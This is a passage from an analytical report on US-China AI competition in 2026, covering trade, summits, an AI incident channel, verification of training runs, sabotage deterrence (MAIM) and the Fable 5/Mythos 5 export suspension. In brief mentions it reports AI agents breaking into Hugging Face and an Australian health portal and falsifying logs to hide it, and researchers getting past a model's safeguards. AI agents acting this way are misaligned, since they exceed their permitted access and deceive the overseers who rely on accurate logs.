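The main pattern held when the researchers generated the random networks in two other ways, but the results for a few countries changed. Under one of these methods, Australia appeared closer to both powers and Russia appeared further from the United States.

These movements do not match the alliances of 2026. India, Singapore and South Korea all signed the San Francisco Declaration, although their research ties had been shifting towards China for two decades. The table shows the direction in which countries moved, not how close they are. India drifted away from the United States, but in 2017–2021 the two still wrote significantly more papers together than chance would predict.

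Gallo and colleagues conclude that AI research is polarising into two spheres of influence, and they liken the competition to the Cold War. They have strong evidence that the US and China are the two poles, but weaker evidence that other countries are dividing into blocs around them, because six of the 30 leading countries, including Japan and France, moved closer to both. Few countries linked Soviet and American science in this way.

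American and Chinese researchers had been drifting apart since the 2000s, when both governments were still encouraging scientific exchange, so policy cannot be the whole explanation. As China trained more researchers of its own, they may have found more partners at home. The data on joint papers end in 2021, before the chip controls and AI becoming so central to the rivalry, so research ties may have weakened since then. The study also covers only published work, and the companies that build frontier models keep much of their best research secret.

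### Trade and rare earths

Trade as a whole has divided much less than trade in chips. *Changing Global Linkages* (2024), by Gita Gopinath and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund, compares current trade with that of the early Cold War using a gravity model, which predicts how much two countries will trade from factors such as their size and distance apart. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, trade between a bloc leaning towards the United States and one leaning towards China fell by roughly 12% relative to trade within each bloc. Direct investment fell by about 20% on the same measure.

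These declines are relative to trade within the blocs. If trade within the blocs had grown by 10%, a relative decline of 12% would mean that trade between them had shrunk by only about 3%. Gopinath and colleagues called the division still relatively small, but warned that the Cold War's history suggests it could get much worse.

The IMF study also found that, unlike in the early Cold War, countries outside both blocs are gaining importance as "connectors" that trade with each side. Vietnam, whose factories use Chinese parts in goods for America, is one example. Connectors keep goods moving, but they do not necessarily make a country less dependent on its rival, because an American buyer of a Vietnamese product may still rely on a Chinese component. The study predates the 2025 tariffs, so it probably understates how far the United States and China have now separated.

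Rare earths, the metals used in powerful magnets, show how far the two economies are from being separate. China mined 69.2% of the world's rare earths in 2024, about six times the American share, according to *Pax Silica* (Byrappa, Buzna and Kovats, 2026). In April 2025, during the tariff war, Beijing began requiring licences to export several of them, along with magnets made from them. In October it announced much wider controls, which would have covered some goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. Washington has similar controls on some foreign-made machines.

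The controls let China put pressure on Washington and win compromises on tariffs, according to the Hungarian foreign-policy institute HIIA. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, compared the October announcement to pointing a bazooka at the free world's supply chains. After talks between Trump and Xi, Beijing agreed to suspend some of the restrictions for a year, according to Lrytas' *URM siūlo viceministrui T. Valiui suteikti įgaliojimus su JAV pasirašyti susitarimą* (2026), a Lithuanian news report.

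The Soviet Union never had this kind of hold over American industry, because the two countries traded very little with each other. China's threat works only while American factories depend on Chinese minerals, so the episode is evidence that the United States and China did not have separate systems in 2025. It also gave Washington its strongest reason to build a separate system. If Pax Silica's members open enough mines and refineries of their own, China will lose much of this leverage, and both governments will have less to fear from cutting the remaining ties.

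## Whether the United States and China can limit the competition

The United States can hurt China by withholding chips, and China can hurt the United States by withholding rare earths, so both have a reason to keep their rivalry within limits. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and discussed AI each time. Their governments agreed to talk about the dangers of AI and to warn each other of serious accidents. By 5 December they had not agreed to any written limit on what either country may build.

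### Three summits

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Xi and Biden affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. A second round of talks never took place after Trump returned to office, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026).

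Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and the two leaders agreed to start talking about AI again. The governments' main accounts of the summit, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026) and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), both describe a "constructive" relationship of "strategic stability" but do not mention AI. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced the agreement in a television interview, and China's foreign ministry confirmed it on 19 May, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. Bessent wanted a protocol to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors" such as criminals and terrorists, which would restrain neither government. He also said Washington could have this conversation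 because it was in the lead.

Xi's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September produced the only AI commitments that both governments have put in writing. The governments set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, planned another exchange for November, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House fact sheet, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and records an agreement between the leaders to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". China's list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and no agreement on terms. The difference is probably only in wording, because Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. He thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence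 sound fake, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination on AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had also agreed on military AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

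AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026) quotes Bessent describing the military pledge in two ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should start without a human. A drone that picks its own targets after a general has ordered the attack would break the first version but not the second. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Even the stricter version would probably not have prevented the strike on the school in Minab, since officials blamed it mainly on human mistakes.

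| Summit | Both governments | Washington only | Beijing only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Talks on AI, and "strategic stability" | A protocol to keep models from non-state actors | Stability requires respect for "core interests" |
| Washington, September | A dialogue and an incident channel | The term "super intelligence" | No additional AI commitment |
| Shenzhen, November | Human control of AI, in general terms | Humans involved in military decisions | Coordination on AI safety risks, and an action plan for strategic stability |

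### Whether the dialogue has met

China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that Chinese and US officials had just held a first dialogue on AI as part of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry evidently did not count the two countries' 2024 meeting in Geneva.

There appears to be no announcement that the November exchange took place as a separate meeting. The two governments had still not given a date for it on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In September, The Korea Times suggested that the planned exchange was the leaders' own meeting in Shenzhen. If so, it took place, but the leaders also had to cover trade, Taiwan and drugs.

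The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump says Xi will attend, according to the Russian news report *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (Argumenty i Fakty, 2026). *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), a German investors' report, cites the South China Morning Post as listing AI regulation among the leaders' topics, along with trade and Taiwan.

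New restrictions have come faster than new agreements. Washington released its rule on remote access to chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. On 30 November, eleven days after the meeting, Beijing announced that exporters would need licences from 29 December for certain legged robots and their main components and software. Reuters has reported that limits on some Chinese AI products will follow.

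### Two meanings of "strategic stability"

During the Cold War, nuclear strategists used "strategic stability" to mean that neither side could gain by striking first, even in a crisis. Washington and Beijing now use the phrase more loosely and mean different things by it.

In *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing*, Zongyuan Zoe Liu (2026) of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, compares the two governments' accounts of the May summit. Liu writes that in Washington "strategic stability" often means reducing risk between rivals. The White House used the phrase to introduce a list of deals on aircraft, farm goods and minerals, and called a new Board of Trade the "cornerstone" of the agreement. For Beijing, strategic stability also sets rules for how the United States should behave.

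Wang Yi said the Chinese definition has four parts: cooperation comes first, competition stays within "proper limits", differences remain manageable, and both sides can count on peace. He added the conditions that each country must respect the other's political system, "core interests" and right to development, and that both must abide by three joint communiqués on their relations, which deal largely with Taiwan. Chinese officials call Taiwan the most important issue between the two countries, but the White House fact sheet did not mention it.

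If stability means avoiding a crisis, Washington can tighten the chip controls and hold a friendly summit in the same week, but if it includes China's right to development, the controls undermine it. American arms sales to Taiwan raise the same problem. In 2024, China refused to follow up a round of nuclear talks because of these sales (Liang 2026, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*).

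After the May summit, The Asia Group's *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit* (2026) called it unclear whether the United States had in effect promised to stop adding export controls. The November rule suggests that Washington did not think it had. Liu calls the ambiguity "mutually useful", since each government could claim success at home. But vague wording is less useful in a dispute, because each side can accuse the other of breaking a promise it never thought it had made.

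### The incident channel and the 1963 hotline

Some commentators have compared the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The real hotline was a pair of teleprinters. Washington and Moscow agreed to install it in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one of Nikita Khrushchev's messages. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft heading towards a damaged US ship were not going to attack anyone.

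In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other at once of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. The US–China AI channel does not yet have such a clear threshold, and neither government has said who would staff it or what a country should do after receiving an alert.

Recent accidents show why a threshold is needed. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models took part in the July break-in at Hugging Face and tried to hide it by falsifying logs, according to Reuters reporting cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. If the same agents had broken into a Chinese hospital or power company, Beijing would have had trouble telling the accident from an American attack. A prompt explanation from Washington might have helped if Beijing had believed it.

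Specialists interviewed by VOA disagree about how broad the channel should be. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks an AI agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country would probably trigger its use. Kyle Chan expects a narrower focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson of Brookings distinguishes accidents from deliberate attacks, and says both leaders should quickly learn of any incident affecting nuclear command systems. Triolo's version would have covered the Hugging Face break-in if the company had been Chinese, but Chan's might not have.

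Triolo also points out that neither government can report an incident it does not know about. Both would first need domestic rules requiring their AI companies to disclose serious incidents. Australia learned in September that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health-data portal in June, and a channel with a similar delay would be of little use in a crisis.

A hotline also works only if both governments are willing to use it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

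### What made arms limits possible in 1972

The hotline let the superpowers explain themselves but did not limit their weapons. The first agreements that did came nine years later. One froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles, and the other restricted each country to two missile defence sites.

Several conditions made these agreements possible. Missile silos were large, fixed and easy to count from the air, and American satellites had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1960. The two governments promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately conceal what the satellites were meant to observe. They also owned all the weapons, so neither had to persuade a private company to comply. By the late 1960s the Soviet Union had roughly caught up, whereas in 1964, when it was far behind, it had rejected an American proposal for a freeze.

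Even then, the agreement limited only launchers, which satellites could count. It did not limit warheads, so both countries put more of them on each missile.

AI meets few of these conditions. Private companies own most of the computing power, and most of its uses are civilian. The most important advances may be a few pages of code. China would also have reason to reject a freeze on computing power while it is far behind, and Washington would have little reason to let China catch up first.

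Nuclear diplomacy between the two countries shows the same difficulty. China has traditionally refused to limit its arsenal until the United States and Russia make deep cuts in theirs. On 19 November Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, and Xi did not repeat that demand in his published remarks. But Liang notes that their statement contains no steps towards limits, and the full text, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI.

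### What inspectors could check

The physical part of AI is the easiest to inspect. A few factories make the most advanced chips, so a register could record where each chip goes. Large data centres are visible from space because they need big buildings, power lines and cooling equipment. Epoch AI has used such evidence to estimate the size of Chinese sites whose owners disclose little about them.

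A rough calculation shows why a frontier training run is hard to hide. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations per second and might average 35% of that during training. A run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law, would then take about 3.3 million chip-days:

10^26 ÷ (0.35 × 10^15 × 86,400) ≈ 3.3 million

A company would need about 33,000 H100s to finish in 100 days, and the chips, servers and cooling would draw roughly 45 megawatts. A hidden cluster of 750 H100s would take about 12 years.

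The calculation becomes less reassuring over time. If better methods cut the compute needed by two-thirds each year, a company could train an equally good model two years later with about 3,700 chips. Inspectors would have to look for ever smaller sites, or the two governments would have to keep lowering the limit.

Finding a data centre does not show what its chips are doing, but the chips could provide some evidence. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would keep training records, and inspectors could check whether these account for the snapshots, much of the time without taking a copy of the model. The method would need chips that neither government could tamper with, and each would have to trust hardware the other might have designed. China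 already worries that American chips could contain hidden backdoors, according to Fudan University.

Other limits are much harder to verify. A country that has a finished model can copy it and run it at many small sites. Inspectors could not easily tell whether a company was using its AI to answer customers or to design a more powerful AI. The Shenzhen pledge is even harder to verify, because a drone that waits for human approval looks the same as one that doesn't, and a software update could turn one into the other. An agreement could therefore cover large training runs fairly well, but it would leave out many of the uses the two governments fear most.

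### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of restraint that does not depend on a treaty. They argued that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence unopposed, because a rival that controlled it could dominate everyone else, and one that lost control of it would put everyone in danger. A threatened state would therefore try to sabotage the project before it succeeded.

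In the 2025 paper "Superintelligence Strategy", Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that a state trying to dominate AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the "mutual assured destruction" of the nuclear age. A rival could begin by spying on the project and then secretly tamper with its training. If that failed, it could attack the power or cooling systems with cyberweapons and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. The three thought this already described the situation of the leading AI powers, and warned that an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence would invite such attacks.

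For the threat to work, each country must be able to see when the other is getting close and stop it in time. Both must know roughly which projects would provoke an attack, and the threat must be believable. A country that holds back must also be confident that its rival will leave its ordinary data centres alone.

The first two conditions are difficult to meet because progress in AI is hard to see. The public learned only in December that unreleased American models had found weaknesses in cryptography. No visible event marks the point at which a very good research assistant becomes a system that can improve itself. Nuclear retaliation follows an obvious attack, but under MAIM a state has to act on uncertain intelligence before the harm occurs. The state might therefore attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

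Sabotage may also fail. The Stuxnet computer worm, which the United States and Israel are widely believed to have built, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, but Iran replaced them and went on enriching uranium. AI projects may recover faster. Developers save copies of a model throughout its training, so an attacker who ruins one copy may set them back only a few days. An attack on a data centre would do more damage, but the developer could move a saved copy elsewhere.

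The greatest danger is escalation between nuclear powers. Let *q* be the chance that a rival's project would lead to domination, *s* the chance that sabotage would stop it, and *w* the chance that sabotage would start a nuclear war. A government that considers domination and nuclear war equally bad gains from an attack only if:

*q* × *s* > *w*

Early in a project, *q* might be 5% and *s* 80%, so an attack makes sense only if the risk of war is below 4%. Later, *q* might rise to 60% while *s* falls to 30%, because the rival has dispersed its copies and strengthened its defences. The government could then accept a risk of up to 18%, even though the attack is less likely to work.

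The formula also helps the case for MAIM. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang put covert methods first, and these probably carry a much lower risk of war than bombing. Stuxnet damaged a programme that Iran's government valued highly, and no war followed. Even sabotage that delayed a project by only a few months, and left a government suspecting that spies had corrupted its model, might persuade that government that racing was not worthwhile.

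China, at least, may know more about its rival's progress than critics assume, because security at the leading American companies is weak. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also wanted to make the system safer by putting data centres far from cities and using AI to help with inspections. A country that fears sabotage has a reason to let inspectors in, because they could show its rival that there is nothing worth attacking.

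MAIM is therefore more plausible as a reason to negotiate than as a substitute for negotiating. It would also make the incident channel harder to use. If each country is known to tamper with the other's AI, a government whose system malfunctions will suspect sabotage and have little reason to believe its rival's denial.

### A personal truce or lasting institutions

Sceptics think the calm of 2026 depends on Trump and Xi personally. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump has about two years left in office, and Democrats gained ground in the November midterm elections. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects Democrats to press for stricter chip controls when the new Congress meets in January, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The trade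 truce also expires that month unless the two governments extend it again.

Beijing may also want calm mainly to gain time. After the May summit, CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) interpreted Xi's talk of stability as an attempt to delay new tariffs and export controls. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) concluded that the strategic competition had not changed. Some Chinese scholars agree, including Zhu Feng of Nanjing University, who called the Shenzhen meeting the friendliest of the year but did not expect it to change America's choice to compete.

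More hopeful observers point to the meetings that officials hold between summits. The Board of Trade, which the leaders created in May, first met on 13 November. Military officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication, and in Shanghai later that month to discuss safety at sea, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) cites analysts who thought the September agreements mattered because they set up working groups that could keep disputes from escalating.

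The AI talks have made less progress than the trade and military ones, but their agenda has become more specific. In May the two governments agreed only to talk. By November Bessent expected them to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report on his speech by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Such exchanges could start without inspectors or a shared view of Taiwan. Chris McGuire, who favours strict chip controls, thinks dialogue could build some confidence but suspects that September's modest results were close to the most the relationship allows.

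The record of earlier institutions supports the sceptics in the short run. China suspended the maritime safety talks in 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024. But they did resume, which is a reason to build such channels even if politics will interrupt them. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University says frequent summits become valuable when they build institutions that can settle disputes without the presidents. The incident channel could begin to meet that standard once both governments have named the officials who will answer it.

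## How the rivalry reaches Europe and other middle powers

Middle powers take no part in meetings between Trump and Xi, but they buy most of their advanced AI, and the chips that run it, from American and Chinese suppliers. US measures against China can therefore cut off supplies to a company in Warsaw or Seoul. The US and China can also use this dependence to bargain for concessions on unrelated matters. Foreign suppliers provide over four-fifths of the technology that the EU uses and about 70% of its cloud services, by official estimates cited in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026).

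### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted organisations that use it to find and fix weaknesses in software.

Three days later the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to obtain a licence before providing either model to "any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person "wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered a bank in Toronto as well as Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. It did not require the company to cut off Americans, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for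 everyone that evening. Its older models stayed available.

Accounts differ on the reason for the order. Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) traces the order to the previous night, when Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had got past the new model's safeguards. At least five other companies called the administration. David Sacks, the White House adviser, said that Amodei refused officials' request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down and did not provide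 details of the threat.

White House officials gave the Washington Post another explanation, summarised in Gyu (2026), *Did the U.S. government’s export restrictions on Anthropic’s model*. They said they had approved 111 organisations for early access to Mythos, then learned that Anthropic had admitted about 50 more, and identifying those took days. They also said they found that the approved list included a South Korean telecoms company with suspected ties to China.

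These accounts are compatible, since officials who already distrusted Anthropic would have taken Amazon's warning more seriously. The evidence that the bypass itself was dangerous is weak. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's later tests, several weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws. Anthropic is an interested party, but Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, also thought the government's response was disproportionate after the company showed her Amazon's report.

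A faulty safeguard is also just as dangerous when the user is American, so it does not explain why the order singled out foreigners. The government probably used export law because it was the quickest tool available, and that law applies only to foreigners. Using it this way was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the order, like the later rule on rented chips, departed from the Commerce Department's old advice on remote access. An American customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order.

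On 26 June Washington let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often.

Allied governments still had to wait for the most capable models. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, received Mythos 5 only in September, after months of negotiation, and did not get the newer version 5.1, according to Techzine. Washington also asked American companies to keep new models from Britain's AI Security Institute, but withdrew the request in October after a British minister lobbied against it, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs US export controls, told Congress in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at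 our disposal", according to S&P Global (2026).

### How allied governments reacted

On 14 June a European Commission spokesperson said that US export controls on Anthropic "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). France went further two days later, when its prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced that the civil service would use a tool built on Mistral's models. He said France could not rely on the goodwill of partners able to cut off access, and added that a French company would replace Palantir at the domestic intelligence agency. Palantir replied that its contract with the agency was still fully in force (Bergen and Nussbaum, *Trump’s Anthropic crackdown sets off AI alarms for US allies*).

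Japan was more concerned with keeping its priority. Finance Minister Satsuki Katayama said on 16 June that Tokyo had not yet received a "precise and official explanation", and that "most-favored" treatment over information would be enough for Japan. The transcript, in the Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki, Minister of Finance* (2026), also records her worry that three days of public release might have made Japanese banks easier to attack. South Korea's science ministry was still confirming the facts on 15 June while it discussed countermeasures, according to Asia Business Daily's *Korea Scrambles Over 'Mythos' Export Controls*.

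The suspension did little practical harm, because Fable 5 had been public for only three days and other strong models remained available, but it did more harm to trust. Cameron Kerry was acting US commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents about American surveillance. In *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* (Kerry, 2026), he recalls that President Obama alarmed people in other countries by reassuring Americans that one surveillance programme did not apply to US citizens. The order on Anthropic's models also treated allies the same as adversaries.

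The Snowden affair is also a reason to doubt that anger at America will make Europe technologically independent. Europeans talked in 2013 of building their own internet, and EU courts later struck down two agreements on sending data to America. More than a decade later, foreign companies still supply most of Europe's cloud computing.

### Quotas on chips

Washington had already tried to limit how much AI computing power friendly countries could buy. In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, his administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. The aim was to stop chips from reaching China through third countries and to keep the largest data centres in places Washington trusted.

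| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Top | The United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan | Almost unlimited |
| Middle | More than 100 countries, including Poland, Portugal, Austria, Switzerland, Israel, India and Singapore | About 50,000 Nvidia H100s per country for 2025–2027, with ways to earn more |
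| Bottom | China, Russia, Iran and others under US arms embargoes | Effectively none |

Seventeen of the EU's 27 members were in the middle tier. Poland was among them, although it is a NATO ally and spends a larger share of its GDP on defence than the United States. The rule also divided the EU's single market, in which goods normally move freely between member states. The Commission protested that Europe was an opportunity for American exporters, not a security risk.

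The quota would have constrained a country with serious AI ambitions. A training run of 10^26 operations needs about 33,000 H100s for 100 days. Poland could have built one cluster of that size, leaving about 17,000 chips for its hospitals, universities and companies until the end of 2027. Small orders did not count against the limit, and a government could double it by signing a security agreement with Washington. The United States can therefore use such a quota to get other countries to adopt American rules.

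No country lost chips under the rule. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. Even so, the tiers showed the Polish and Portuguese governments that being a US ally did not guarantee them American chips.

### American rules for foreign machines

US export law can also apply to products that never pass through the United States. A foreign machine falls under American rules if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value, usually 25% but zero for some chip-making tools. The foreign direct product rule also covers goods made with American software or equipment, even if they contain no American parts. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses some American tools, and in 2020 Washington used the rule to stop Taiwan's TSMC from making chips for Huawei.

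The Netherlands has felt this pressure most, because of ASML. The light source in its extreme-ultraviolet machines comes from a subsidiary in San Diego. In 2019, after American lobbying, the Dutch government let ASML's licence to ship such a machine to China lapse, and in September 2023 it began requiring licences for some of the company's older machines too. A month later Washington claimed authority over exports of two still older models to advanced Chinese factories. In September 2024 the Dutch government took over the licensing of those two models.

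When the United States extended its controls on foreign-made chipmaking tools in December 2024, it exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which already had similar controls, but not South Korea, Taiwan, Israel, Singapore or Malaysia. So an ally can keep legal authority over its own exports if it restricts roughly what Washington would. China still accounted for about 36% of ASML's 2024 sales, mostly of older machines, so the Dutch have not had to give up the Chinese market.

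The EU has since moved closer to American rules through its own procedures. On 19 November 2026 it extended its export controls to more data-centre chips, according to National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026). The new thresholds, computing performance of at least 1,600 points and a density of at least 5.92, also appear in the American rule of October 2023. The EU may have adopted them because it shares Washington's concerns, or because a common standard makes American chips easier to buy.

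Beijing can put pressure on the same companies. Nexperia is a Dutch maker of simple chips for cars, with a Chinese owner that Washington had blacklisted. In September 2025 the United States extended its restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and the next day the Dutch government gave itself power to block Nexperia's decisions, citing fears that the company's technology would leave Europe. China then stopped exports from the Chinese plants that package most of Nexperia's chips. Carmakers warned that production might stop, and in November the Dutch suspended their order. The chips had nothing to do with AI, but the Netherlands would be in the same position if the two powers fought over a company that made AI hardware.

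### Tariffs and digital law

In July 2025 the EU accepted a 15% American tariff on most of its goods to avoid a higher one. In the joint statement of 21 August that set out the deal, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and planned to adopt technology security requirements in line with American ones. Both sides also promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". The Commission insisted that its laws on online content and on the market power of large platforms were not part of the deal.

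Four days later Trump threatened extra tariffs and restrictions on American chip exports against any country whose digital taxes or rules discriminated against American companies. In November Lutnick told EU ministers in Brussels that they should change their digital rules if they wanted lower tariffs on steel. In December the US trade representative's office named European service companies that could face retaliation, including Mistral.

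The EU kept enforcing its laws. It fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025 for abusing its position in online advertising, although news organisations reported that the trade commissioner had delayed the decision for several days. It fined Elon Musk's X €120 million in December. The Commission also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in the autumn of 2026, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

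The effect of American pressure on new laws is harder to judge, because officials rarely admit to yielding to it and a rule they quietly drop is much harder to trace than a fine they cancel. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses by up to 16 months. American officials disliked the act, but large European companies had also asked for a delay, so the proposal is weak evidence of American influence. The economist Cristina Caffarra, who campaigns for European technology, told reporters that pressure from Washington had led the Commission to weaken a plan to favour European suppliers.

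A technology agreement can become a bargaining chip in disputes over other issues. In December 2025 the United States reportedly suspended a technology deal with Britain because of a dispute over British food safety standards.

### The pull from China

Chinese suppliers attract customers mainly with low prices. Semafor's *AI price war begins* reports that Anthropic's Fable model costs roughly 50 times as much per token as DeepSeek's V4, and that some companies save up to 95% by using expensive models only for difficult work. At that price ratio, a company would have to send about 97% of its tokens to the cheaper model to save 95%. The June suspension also gave buyers a political reason to switch, and South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* (2026) described an opening for Chinese developers.

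How much a user depends on China varies with the product. On 30 January 2025 Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's chatbot, which sends users' questions to DeepSeek's servers, because the company would not adequately explain how it handled personal data. An Italian company could still download the model and run it on servers in Milan without sending anything to China, and would need DeepSeek only for new versions.

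Robots create a more lasting dependence, because a factory that installs Chinese robots needs physical spare parts, repairs and software updates for years. Beijing showed that it is willing to require export licences for such technology when it announced controls on legged robots on 30 November 2026. It has already used its hold over rare earths in this way. Buying a European robot does not always avoid the problem, since the Chinese appliance maker Midea took over KUKA, one of Germany's leading robot makers, in a deal that began in 2016.

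### The trap

Winter-Levy and Leicht (2026) combined several of these dangers into one argument in *The AI Divide*, published in Foreign Affairs in February, four months before the order to Anthropic. They think AI could leave most countries in "technological vassalage". Countries that missed earlier technologies could adopt them later and catch up, but Winter-Levy and Leicht expect AI to be different because the leaders' advantages reinforce each other. More computing power produces better models, which attract more users, whose payments buy more computing power.

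In their account, a middle power depends on decisions in Washington and Beijing for access to the best AI. It suffers AI's harms, such as lost jobs and more cybercrime, whether or not it shares the benefits, and it has little influence over how companies develop the technology. Refusing to use AI does not help, since the country still has to compete with economies that use it and defend itself against hackers who do.

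Building data centres at home only partly reduces a country's dependence on foreign AI. Winter-Levy and Leicht note that a foreign model in a German data centre soon falls behind unless its developer keeps updating it, and that the chips wear out and need replacing. They also argue that AI, unlike oil or weapons, "cannot be stockpiled", because every question to a frontier model needs a working connection to somebody else's computers.

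That is true of closed models, but a country that kept an open-weight model in reserve would still have AI after a cut-off, though of somewhat lower quality. Winter-Levy and Leicht accept that the trap is less serious if second-best models are good enough. They also name assets that the leaders cannot easily do without, above all ASML's machines.

### Using AI without owning it

Some Europeans reply that they can benefit from the best models without building them. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said in September 2026 that Europe need not develop frontier technology to gain the most from it, according to a Brussels report republished by the Armenian news site Mitk. Max Junestrand runs Legora, a Swedish company worth €6 billion that sells an AI tool to law firms. He called the ambition to build a competitive frontier laboratory wishful thinking and wanted Europe to think harder about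 how it uses AI.

AI use in Europe is growing. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20% of EU companies with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% in 2024 and 8% in 2023. The share ranged from 42% in Denmark to about 5% in Romania. Microsoft estimates that about 45% of working-age people in Norway and 41% in France used AI in the first half of 2025, compared with 26.3% in the United States. Norway has no frontier developer, so a country can evidently use AI more widely than one that develops it.

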